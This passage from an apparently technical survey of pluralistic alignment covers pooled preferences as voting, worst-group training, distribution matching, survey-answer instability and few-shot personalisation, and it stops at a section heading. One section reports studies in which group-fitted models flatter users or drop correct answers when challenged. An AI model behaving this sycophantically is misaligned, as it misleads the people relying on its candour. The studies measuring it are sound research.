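of them. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward gap of $\log(0.66/0.34)$, which also happens to be about 0.66. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and the KL weight is 0.1, the best model gives A with probability $\sigma(0.66/0.1)$, or about 99.9%. A two-to-one lead has become near-unanimity. The small KL weight is responsible, since with a weight of 1 the tuned model would give A 66% of the time.

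Maximising the pooled reward is only one of several things the company could aim for. The table gives the chance that a user receives the answer she would have picked:

| Aim | How often the model gives A | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pooled reward | 99.9% | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Match the distribution of choices | 66% | 63% | 37% | 55% |
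| Separate answer for each group | A to the majority, B to the minority | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Pooling gives the best average of any approach that treats everyone alike, but the majority gets nearly all the benefit. An even split treats the groups equally but lowers the average by 16 percentage points. Matching the distribution pleases neither group well, but it suits a model whose outputs should represent a population, such as one that simulates survey respondents. Giving each group its own answer serves everyone, but it requires identifying who is asking, and some answers, such as a company's refund policy, have to be the same for everyone.

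Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call the last two aims distributional and steerable pluralism. They add Overton pluralism, where the model covers the range of people's views. A model can present several views on car-free streets, but it can't write an email that opens both with and without a greeting.

### Pooling as an election

Pooling comparisons amounts to holding an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can take any value for any option.

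*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. If a colour gets a point each time a person ranks it above another colour, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. For a language model, the options are usually its own drafts, so the choice of drafts to compare can decide which one wins.

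Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the three people who like blue falsely rank red last, the count becomes blue 6, green 5 and red 4, so blue wins.

Comparisons also give little information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a few badly need that information. Suppose 80% of users gain 0.1 from other content, and 20% gain 1 from reading about the grant. Average utility is then 0.2 for the grant information and 0.08 for the other content. But if users reliably pick what they prefer, the other content wins about 80% of comparisons.

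Less reliable users would give a better result here. If their reliability $\kappa$ is 50, the richer students choose the other content 99% of the time, and it wins 79% of all comparisons. At $\kappa = 1$, they choose it only 52% of the time because they hardly care which they get, whereas the poorer students still choose the grant information 73% of the time. The grant information then wins 53% of comparisons. Some noise helps because people make more mistakes when less is at stake, so their error rate shows how much the choice matters to them.

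*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by an alignment method's distortion, which is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. The paper assumes that utilities range from 0 to 1 and that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below $\kappa/2$. At $\kappa = 5$, even the best method may reach only about 40% of the highest achievable average utility.

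RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. Their distortion is at least about $\kappa$ without a KL limit. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in $\kappa$, and it has no upper bound if the texts in a pair aren't drawn independently. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility a typical chatbot loses.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the optimal $\kappa/2$, whatever the KL limit. It treats training as a game between two models and looks for a model whose texts win at least half their comparisons against any other model's. In the colour example it always picks blue. In the opening example, without a KL limit, it always picks A, because A wins 66% of the time. So Nash learning avoids the problem with Borda count but still leaves the minority with nothing. Gölz and colleagues themselves call high average utility a minimal requirement.

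Restricting the reward function to a weighted sum of a text's features, as when developers train only a model's last layer, causes further problems. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that a reward fitted this way can violate even Pareto optimality, the rule that an option everyone prefers to another should rank higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the counterexample. Everyone agrees which of two options is better, but the options differ so little that ranking them correctly barely lowers the loss, and comparisons between other options determine their order. The flaw seems fixable, since Hollender and Kraiczy have shown, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss restores Pareto optimality.

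*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) notes that some voting criteria, such as electing any option that a majority ranks first, have no clear counterpart for a reward model, which has to score texts rather than choose a winner.

### Giving more weight to the group that is doing badly

Group Robust Preference Optimization minimises the largest of the groups' DPO losses. Ramesh and colleagues also put the group's name in the prompt, so the model can learn to give different groups different answers. In principle, no group then has to compromise, and the groups compete only for training effort.

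The algorithm keeps a weight $\alpha_g$ for each group. At every step it draws a comparison from the pooled data, computes the loss $\ell$ on it and updates the weight of the group it came from:

$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\left(\eta\, \frac{N}{N_g}\, \ell\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the number from group $g$. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for drawing small groups less often. The algorithm then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and multiplies the model's update by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

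If the sales team has a loss of 0.3 and the lawyers have a loss of 0.9, both weights start at 50%, and $\eta = 1$, the lawyers' weight rises to about 65% after one round, 77% after two and 95% after five, assuming the losses don't change. In practice, the lawyers' loss falls as their weight rises, and the weights settle.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with two groups. It beat both ordinary training and a simpler correction that only adjusts for group size, and its advantage was largest when the groups differed in both size and preferences. They then used a squared-loss version of the method to train Gemma-2B on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The worst-served country had a lower loss and higher accuracy than under the same training without group weights, and the gap between countries narrowed.

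Results were poor at first for the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the paper's list. Lack of data doesn't explain this, since those groups had 570 and 712 examples, compared with 309 for China. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the base model was worse at these groups' answers.

The paper aims to match each country's distribution of answers, but its test doesn't fully measure this. In every training pair, the preferred answer was the country's most popular option and the other was picked at random from the rest. If 45% of Egyptians chose something else, their answers were never treated as preferred. The method protects small groups from large ones, but not minorities within a group.

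### When nobody has labelled the groups

Companies often don't know which group an annotator belongs to. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) recover the groups from the annotators' comparisons. They start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts her choices. They then retrain each reward model on its annotators' comparisons and repeat until the assignments stop changing. In their experiments with two simulated groups, every user was in the right group after four rounds. The procedure needs several comparisons from each person and a guess at the number of groups.

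Next, they train the language model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and makes a PPO update to increase that reward.

Their case for doing this rests on what they call an impossibility result. If one reward has to serve everybody, then group $u$ falls short of the result it would get from a model trained for it alone by at least

$$C\,\varepsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u)$$

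where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the annotators, $\varepsilon_u$ measures how far its preferences differ from the other groups', and $C$ collects constants such as the KL weight. In the opening example, $\varepsilon$ is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The product $\varepsilon_u(1-\eta_u)$ is 0.56 for the minority and 0.24 for the majority, which is exactly how far the pooled 66% lies from the minority's 10% and the majority's 90%.

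"Impossibility" is a strong word for the theorem's result. One reward can't fully satisfy groups that want different things, but neither can any single answer. In the opening example, MaxMin-RLHF would choose an even split, which leaves both groups well short of what they would get from their own models.

In the first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for a simulated majority of 80% that liked positive reviews and a minority of 20% that liked short ones. These preferences don't conflict, since a review can easily be both positive and short. With a single reward, the model wrote positive reviews and ignored length. MaxMin-RLHF improved on this by producing reviews that were both positive and short.

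The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing annotators who had been given different preferences. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. At ten to one, it was right 72% of the time for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 then judged the tuned models against the original on 50 prompts. The table shows the win rates for the group that the unequal data put in the minority:

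| Pair of groups | Single reward, 10:1 data | Single reward, 1:1 data | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| P2 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| P3 | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

The middle column is the fair comparison for MaxMin-RLHF, which appears to have learned its rewards from equal numbers of users in each group. The gains over that column are 8, 2 and 3 points, and with only 50 prompts, differences of this size could easily be chance. The paper instead emphasises the gap between the first and last columns. The method also takes a lot of computation. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less demanding alternative, notes that MaxMin-RLHF has to train several reward models and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

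### Weighting groups without pooling their data

Ramesh's and Chakraborty's methods need all the comparisons in one place. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) leaves the data with the groups. A central server sends the language model's answers to every group. Each group scores them on its own computer, using a predictor like the one in Group Preference Optimization, and returns only the scores.

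The server has to turn these scores into one reward. It keeps a running record $h_g$ of how well the model has served each group, made up of 80% of the old record and 20% of the latest average score. It then sets the weights

$$\alpha_g = \frac{\exp\big((1-h_g)/0.1\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big((1-h_{g'})/0.1\big)}$$

Two groups with records of 0.8 and 0.6 get weights of 12% and 88%. The reward for an answer that the $N$ groups score $r_1, \dots, r_N$ is

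$$\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} \exp(\alpha_g r_g)\right)$$

which behaves much like a weighted average. Unlike the minimum, it never ignores a group completely. Once the groups' scores are nearly equal, the server switches to a plain average.

Srewa and colleagues compared APPA with always averaging the scores and always using the lowest one. The model had to produce a distribution over survey answers. Each cell gives the average group's alignment score, followed by the worst-off group's:

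| Model and survey | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, international | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, international | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, international | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Gemma-2-2B, US | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, US | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |

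APPA leads in every row. It lost in the remaining combination, Qwen on the US questions, with an average of 0.780 against 0.823 for using the minimum.

Results were more mixed when the model had to rank the options instead. On international questions, Gemma's worst-group score was 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with averaging, which is the paper's headline 28% improvement. On US questions, APPA never had the best worst-group score. Gemma and Qwen did slightly better on that measure before any reinforcement learning than they did with APPA.

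As in the same researchers' 2025 study, the scores measure agreement with the predictor, not with the survey results. The prompt also refers only to "a typical group", so every country gets the same answer. APPA can find a better compromise, but it can't give two opposed groups what each wants.

### Whether the worst-off group should come first

Chakraborty and colleagues appeal to the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by its worst-off member. The Pell Grant example is a good argument for this rule because a high average can hide a serious failure for a few people, and comparisons don't show how serious it is. Someone who can't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose may reasonably guard against the worst outcome.

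However, everybody else can end up much worse off. In the opening example, suppose the minority made up 1% of users instead of 30%. The even split would still be the best result for the worst-off group, but the average user's chance of getting her preferred answer would fall from 89% to 50%. Ramesh and colleagues concede that their objective may be too conservative, and they offer a version that trades worst-case against average performance, but they leave open how to set the trade-off.

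Identifying the group with the lowest reward is also a technical problem, because comparisons only determine the gaps between rewards and each group's zero is arbitrary. The even split follows if A is worth +1.1 to the majority and −1.1 to the minority, with the signs reversed for B. If we instead set A's reward to 0 for both groups, B is worth −2.2 to the majority and +2.2 to the minority. The majority then has the lower average reward whenever B has any chance of appearing, so the rule picks A every time. Both scales fit the comparisons equally well, so anyone using MaxMin-RLHF has to choose how to compare the groups' rewards, and the data can't determine that choice.

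Comparing losses, as Ramesh and colleagues do, avoids the arbitrary zero but favours unpredictable groups. If a group's members choose at random, no model can bring their loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, whereas the loss can fall to 0.33 for a group that chooses consistently 90% of the time. The algorithm may therefore keep adding weight to a group whose loss it can't reduce any further.

Aiming at the worst-off group doesn't always help it. In three of the five rows of Srewa and colleagues' table, training on the lowest group score left the worst-off group with a slightly lower score than plain averaging did. They attribute this to ignoring what the model could have learned from the other groups' scores. The differences are small, but they suggest a softer weighting is the better default even for someone who cares mainly about the worst-off group.

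### Matching the spread of opinion

If the aim is to reproduce the 66 to 34 split, SFT on the answers people chose is a more natural choice than preference tuning, because A makes up 66% of the targets. DPO treats the other 34% as noise around a shared preference. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that, during training, DPO increasingly favoured the majority's texts, while its reward margins for the minority's preferred texts stayed negative and fell further.

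Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), has the model state an opinion before it writes. The probability of text $y$ for request $x$ becomes

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{b} p(b \mid x)\, p(y \mid b, x)$$

where $b$ is one of a few opinions, which the paper calls beliefs. To draft emails for a staff of whom 60% prefer getting straight to the point, the model would first pick "straight to the point" with probability 0.6 or "with a greeting" with probability 0.4, then write an email to match.

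Each factor has its own training loss. One uses the KL divergence to bring the model's probabilities for the opinions close to their actual shares in the group. The other is the DPO loss with the opinion included in the prompt, so the model no longer ranks a text for one opinion against a text for another. In the opening example, the model would learn to prefer A after one opinion and B after the other, so the comparisons would no longer contradict each other.

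Yao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, both old and small. GPT-3.5 turned international survey questions into short dialogues, with a reply for each survey answer. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's opinions and the country's for Pythia, where lower is better:

| | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
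| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO roughly tripled SFT's distance, while GDPO cut SFT's distance by a third or more. Nearly all of GDPO's improvement comes from the loss on the opinions, since training with only the DPO part didn't help calibration. GDPO also came closest to the real distribution of ratings when the models wrote Amazon film reviews, with the star rating as the opinion.

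However, the distances measure only the stated opinions, and a model can state opinions in the right proportions and then write text that doesn't express them. GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of the Pythia replies expressed the opinion the model had just stated, compared with 44% to 47% for SFT. This check may be too strict, because GPT-4o's own replies passed only about 55% of the time.

A model can also match the overall total while being wrong about which group holds which view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally sized groups that choose A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities still matches the overall 50%.

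GDPO needs data in which each text is paired with a stated opinion, as a film review is with a rating. Most preference datasets lack these labels, so Yao and colleagues suggest adding them with software that detects a text's stance. The method also trains a separate model for each group, so matching the spread of opinion in three countries would require three models.

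## What changes when a model is fitted to a group

Most of the methods described so far are graded on how closely a model's answers match a group's. That grade doesn't show what else the training changed. A model trained on opinions its audience likes might also become more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or candour. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, measured both effects together. (The first author is not the Zhao behind Group Preference Optimization.)

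One study fitted four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to 13 groups of Americans: Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and three categories each of education, income and marital status. Each model was fitted to each group in three separate ways, with a persona prompt, SFT and DPO, which gave 156 conditioned models.

### From survey question to training pair

The data came from OpinionQA, which also records individual answers. A language model rewrote each question as a message a user might send to an assistant. A question about remote work, for instance, might become "Lots of companies are ordering people back to the office. What's your take?" The language model also wrote short replies, each arguing for one of the survey's answers, and a model judge removed any that refused or hedged.

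Zhao and colleagues built pairs of replies for each group. The preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer, and the rejected reply argued for any other answer. They used the pairs for DPO and only the preferred replies for SFT. Groups that were compared received the same amount of training. For example, the two parties each got 28,170 pairs on the same 939 questions. Zhao and colleagues kept 265 questions for testing.

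Using only each group's most common answer discards a lot of information. A question entered the training set only if the groups being compared had different most common answers. If 51% of men and 49% of women say yes to a yes-or-no question, the two models learn to argue opposite sides. If 95% of men and 55% of women say yes, the question is dropped because most people in both groups gave the same answer. Some questions also asked about people's own lives rather than their opinions. For example, Pew asked people whether they had reduced their work hours to balance work and family. Most Democrats in the data said they had and most Republicans said they had not, so the chatbots were trained to defend these answers as if they were opinions.

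The persona prompt was a single line describing the user, such as "Political leaning: Republican", without an instruction to answer as a Republican would. The results therefore show how much a model tailors its opinions to a label, and a prompt with a direct instruction to give the group's view might do better.

### Every group gained, but unequally

Zhao and colleagues determined a conditioned model's stance on a test question by computing the probability it assigned to the replies for each answer. They then counted how often the most probable answer was also the group's most common one. Averaged over all models and groups, the two matched on 40% of questions before any conditioning, 41% with the persona prompt, 45% after SFT and 47% after DPO. Unlike the alignment score, this measure doesn't account for how the rest of the group answered.

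Averaging the published figures over the four models gives these results for the groups with the clearest differences:

| Group | Before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% |
| Never married | 40.3% | 49.1% |
| Married or partnered | 40.0% | 44.9% |

All 13 groups gained on average, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened in each of the five categories.

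The researchers resampled the test questions to check which of these differences could be due to the particular questions chosen. Democrats gained 6.1 points more than Republicans and women gained 6.3 points more than men, and both differences appeared in all four models. Differences by education and income could not be distinguished from chance. The never-married gained 3.6 points more than the married, but that result is weak. Its 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 6.7 points, and with eleven comparisons, one borderline result could easily arise by chance.

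These tests apply to the gains, not to the final gaps. Men started 1.8 points ahead, so the first 1.8 points of women's extra gain only closed that lead.

A model could also score higher just by moving towards answers that are popular with everyone. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions on which two groups had different most common answers. They compared how often a model picked its own group's answer with how often a model fitted to another group picked that same answer:

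| | Own group's model | Other group's model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.000 |
| Persona prompt | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.021 |
| SFT | 0.377 | 0.303 | 0.074 |
| DPO | 0.406 | 0.280 | 0.127 |

With DPO, the values in the second column fell below their starting point, so the models learned something specific to their groups. With SFT, they rose slightly, which suggests that a little of SFT's improvement came from generally popular answers. Under DPO, the gap between groups was largest for politics (0.268) and smallest for marital status (0.072).

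### Testing for sycophancy without revealing the user

If a test message reveals that the user is a Republican, a warmer reply might be a reaction to that information rather than a lasting change in the model. The researchers therefore removed demographic cues from the test inputs and had the trained models answer without a persona.

Two of the tests used factual questions. In the first, the user hinted at a wrong answer or doubted the right one, and the researchers measured how much the model's accuracy fell. In the second, the user replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the researchers counted how often the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

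The other set consisted of posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, so affirming them was unwarranted. A model judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 for validation (how strongly it affirms the poster), indirectness (how much it hedges) and framing (how fully it accepts the poster's account).

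A language model had first removed posts that gave away the author's background. In an audit of 120 posts that passed the filter, human readers could still infer gender in 18% and marital status in 18%, but political leaning in only one post. The political comparison is therefore the least affected by such posts.

### What happened to sycophancy

These are the average scores after conditioning, over all models and groups:

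| | Persona prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to a misleading user (points) | 4.1 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| Correct answers that became wrong when challenged (% of questions) | 13.0 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Validation (1–5) | 2.79 | 2.52 | 2.80 |
| Indirectness (1–5) | 3.29 | 1.93 | 3.33 |
| Framing (1–5) | 4.45 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

SFT changed the models' manner most. It lowered indirectness in all 52 of its models, by more than a full point. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DPO changed less because its loss keeps the model close to the reference model. A simpler explanation is that every reply in the training data was written to take a side without hedging. SFT trains the model to imitate those replies, so it teaches bluntness along with the opinion. DPO trains the model to prefer one reply over another, and since both are equally blunt, the model learns little about bluntness.

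Averages over methods hide the differences between groups. Three of the seven measures varied by group more than chance would explain: validation and the two measures of how a model responds to "Are you sure?" Accuracy lost to a misleading user, probably the most worrying kind of sycophancy, did not. Here are the validation scores for the groups at either end of three categories, again averaged over the four models:

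| Group | Persona prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 2.75 | 2.62 | 2.93 |
| Republicans | 2.49 | 2.44 | 2.66 |
| Women | 2.97 | 2.34 | 2.82 |
| Men | 2.76 | 2.36 | 2.76 |
| High school or less | 2.91 | 2.48 | 2.72 |
| College degree | 2.71 | 2.60 | 2.84 |

Each category used its own sample of posts, so scores are comparable only within a category. The education rows show how prompting with a persona differs from training on a group's opinions. Models told that the user had little education affirmed the user more, while models trained on the opinions of less educated people affirmed users less.

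The political difference under DPO is the best supported. Validation fell from the original models' level in all four Republican models and rose in three of the four Democratic ones. When challenged, the Democratic models gave up correct answers on 10% of questions and the Republican models on 13%.

It is doubtful whether the change in validation is sycophancy. In one Reddit post, a father had refused to let his 14-year-old daughter join an astronomy club. The Democratic version of Llama-3.1-8B called him a concerned parent but questioned his reasoning. The Republican version told him in cooler language that he was not in the wrong, and it got the lower validation score. If sycophancy means siding with the user, the Republican reply was more sycophantic. The training item most similar to the post was a survey question on whether girls get enough encouragement, which the two groups had answered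 differently. Zhao and colleagues accept that such shifts may be opinions carried over from the training data rather than deference.

Their main conclusion is that a single overall sycophancy score would be misleading. When the seven measures are averaged, increases in some can offset decreases in others. Nine of the 52 DPO models would then look unchanged, even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation in each.

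But the researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be noise. With SFT on Qwen-2.5-7B, the effect of a misleading user on accuracy ranged from a 4-point gain for the model fitted to the least educated group to a 17-point loss for the one fitted to the never-married. A second training run, or a run on groups made by dividing respondents at random, would show how much of that range comes from differences between the groups.

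### How stable survey answers are

The fit figures depend on a model having an opinion for a survey question to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this by changing only how they presented the questions. They gave 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied whether the options ran from "very important" down to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the models replied with a number or with the words. All five models changed their answers. The average change was often larger than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

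The answer options also affect which preferences a model appears to have. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. On a scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time, so the apparent bias came from forcing a choice. This is relevant to the conversational training pairs above, which also leave out every neutral reply.

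Prompting the models to answer as people from a given country didn't bring their answers close to the human ones. Even with an optimised prompt, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. That figure probably overstates the gap, because the models always gave their single most probable answer, whereas a country's answer presumably averages over many people and so is closer to the middle of the scale.

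Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, shows that the method of getting answers from a model can greatly change how closely they match a group's. He asked four small open models 143 questions from the World Values Survey and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and he sampled many answers, the mean squared distance between its answers and Americans' was 0.022, about the distance between two Western countries. When he took only its most probable response, the distance was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

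A model could also reproduce every percentage in a poll and still be a poor stand-in for the people who answered it, if it gets the correlations between their answers wrong. For instance, people who worry about social justice often worry about the environment too. Libovický compared these correlations in models and people. The Mistral set-up with the excellent score of 0.022 had a correlation pattern 1.62 away from the American one, while no two countries were more than 0.95 apart. Its answers were too strongly correlated with each other.

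*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) cites decades of research showing that the wording and order of questions also affect people's answers. The evidence conflicts on whether such changes affect models in the same way. Libovický cites a study in which models' sensitivity to phrasing mirrored human biases, while *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites another in which models reacted to changes that do not affect people's answers.

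Some of the instability is easy to reduce. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) averages each answer over 6 to 20 paraphrases of the question and gets steadier results. But its models still tended to choose some labels over others regardless of meaning, such as "somewhat important" over "moderately important". Zhao and colleagues avoid that problem because they don't give their models a list of options. However, they phrased each test question in only one way, so their figures may still depend on the wording.

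### From multiple choice to free text

A model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it writes when a user asks for advice. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites research in which a model's most probable first token, which many studies take as its survey answer, often did not match what the model wrote when it could answer freely.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short decisions with longer arguments. In the short version, models chose between two actions in everyday dilemmas, and the researchers inferred which values the choices favoured. In the long version, models were told to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, beginning with the values they preferred. The two rankings of values correlated only weakly. Long answers with different numbers of arguments also disagreed, more so on OpinionQA topics than on everyday dilemmas. The order of arguments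 is a rough measure of what a model favours, so noise must partly explain why the correlation was weak. Even so, these results give little reason to assume that a model that scores well on a survey will do as well in an essay.

Training on survey answers can nonetheless change behaviour elsewhere. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked three open models to rate statements about ten basic values, such as security and achievement. They then used SFT to lower the ratings for one value to the minimum while keeping the others unchanged. Their main test used Reddit posts like those in the sycophancy study. In one post, a woman who had just got out of debt refused a friend a large loan. A model trained to rate security low should be more likely to blame her.

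On average, the three models' verdicts moved in the expected direction by 5%, 11% and 18%, on a measure that gives half credit for a shift to a neutral verdict. The effect depended heavily on the value. Lowering the ratings for conformity changed the survey answers, but the verdicts moved slightly the wrong way in all three models. DPO barely worked, shifting verdicts by 1%, −4% and 0%, although it was the better method for Zhao and colleagues. The training data probably explain the difference, since DPO here compared statements of a value with their opposites instead of comparing replies to a user. The test was still multiple choice, because it measured the probabilities of three verdicts.

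Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *From Surveys to Narratives* that training a model only on World Values Survey answers can make it represent different cultures' norms as more alike and can interfere with its factual knowledge. Adding Wikipedia descriptions of cultures and examples of social norms to the training data made the models' versions of different cultures more distinct, but had mixed effects on other tasks.

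The Reddit replies in the sycophancy study differed by group, so training on a group's survey answers also changes the model's free-text writing. Nobody in these studies checked whether that writing suits the group. A fair test would be to ask Republicans whether they prefer the advice of the model trained on Republicans' answers.

### What a demographic label says about a person

Even a perfect estimate of a group's opinion may predict any one member's opinion poorly. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured this using about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people of how offensive, polite, intimate, safe or positive texts were. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an ID number for the person.

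When the model had seen other ratings by the same people, demographics helped a little and the ID number helped much more. Adding demographics to the ID number didn't help further. When the people were new, demographics made almost no difference.

The two results seem to conflict, since a real link between, say, age and politeness ought to help with new people too. Orlikowski and colleagues explained this by comparing people with a common profile to people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data. Demographics helped mostly with the unique profiles. The model was using the profile to identify individuals in its training data and had learned very little about the groups themselves.

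This is consistent with the work on predicting survey results. Suppose 55% of engineers and 45% of salespeople want emails to open with a greeting. A model could predict both figures exactly, but guessing a particular colleague's preference from them would be right only 55% of the time. Real differences between groups are often about this small, as they were in Imam's European data. The study of ratings also left out political leaning, and a label for it would surely be more informative on political questions.

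### Stereotyping and the bias of the default model

Critics charge that fitting a model to a group turns a statistical tendency into a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond to a demographic label by drawing on stereotypes instead of observed preferences. They argue that labels are best used to define a population and check results for it, not to infer a standard group viewpoint. According to earlier work cited in *Probable but Not Valid*, language models already portray identity groups as more uniform than they are. Training on each group's most common answer makes this worse, because it treats a 51% majority the same as unanimous agreement.

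Defenders of fitting models to groups reply that a model left unadapted still suits some groups better than others. Before any conditioning, the models in the sycophancy study matched Democrats' most common answer on 40.5% of questions and Republicans' on 34.9%. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) concludes that advanced models don't reflect the diversity of human values, and attributes this to current alignment practice.

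The reply is right about the default, but it doesn't show that group fitting fixes the problem. With equal training, Republicans ended at 41.7%, about where Democrats had started, and the gap between the parties grew from 5.6 to 11.7 points. Closing the gap would take extra effort for the group that is behind, as in worst-group training.

The usefulness of a model fitted to a group depends on its purpose. A campaign worker who wants to know how Republicans might react to a leaflet needs an accurate picture of the group's opinions, including the minority views. But if an assistant guesses that a user is Republican and changes its advice to suit, it is trying to help one person, and the label is weak evidence about most of what she wants. A few examples of her own judgements would probably be more informative, as the ID numbers were for Orlikowski's model.

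## Learning from fewer than ten demonstrations

A user's own emails should be a better guide to her taste than a demographic label, but seven emails are very little training data. A model trained on them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) soon overfits, memorising the emails instead of learning what they have in common. DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization) adds the negative examples that SFT lacks, using texts the model writes itself as bad examples and the user's emails as good ones.

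### From seven texts to 280

Each demonstration comes with a prompt, such as "Write an email reminding a colleague about a late draft". Shaikh and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. Run SFT on the demonstrations, and stop before the model has memorised them.
2. Have the current model write ten answers to each prompt.
3. Rank all the texts. The demonstrations come first, then the model's latest answers, then those from the round before, and so on back to the first round.
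4. Draw pairs from this ranking and train the model on them with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).
5. After ten training steps, return to step 2 with the updated model.

The reference model in the DPO loss stays the same throughout. It is the model that came out of step 1.

Each training step uses about 24 pairs. Around 17 (70%) compare a demonstration with one of the current model's answers, which targets the model's remaining faults. About five (20%) compare a demonstration with an answer from an earlier round, to keep earlier faults from returning. The remaining two or so (10%) compare a later answer with an earlier one.

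Suppose the first-round drafts open with "I hope this message finds you well" and close with a paragraph of thanks. By the third round, the drafts have lost the opening but kept the thanks. Comparing a demonstration with a third-round draft teaches the model to drop the thanks, while comparing a third-round draft with a first-round draft teaches it that removing the opening was an improvement. Without comparisons between drafts, the seven demonstrations would be the only preferred texts, and training would make everything else the model writes less likely.

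In the experiments, training took 40 steps, and the model generated new answers every ten steps. With seven prompts and ten answers per prompt, these four rounds produced 280 texts. Pairing each demonstration with the 40 answers to its prompt gives 280 comparisons, and pairing answers from different rounds gives another 4,200. Training draws about 960 pairs, of which roughly 860 include a demonstration, so each of the 280 comparisons is used about three times on average. The 280 texts show how the model writes but add no information about the user, so DITTO still learns about her only from how they differ from her seven texts.

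### The theory behind the loop

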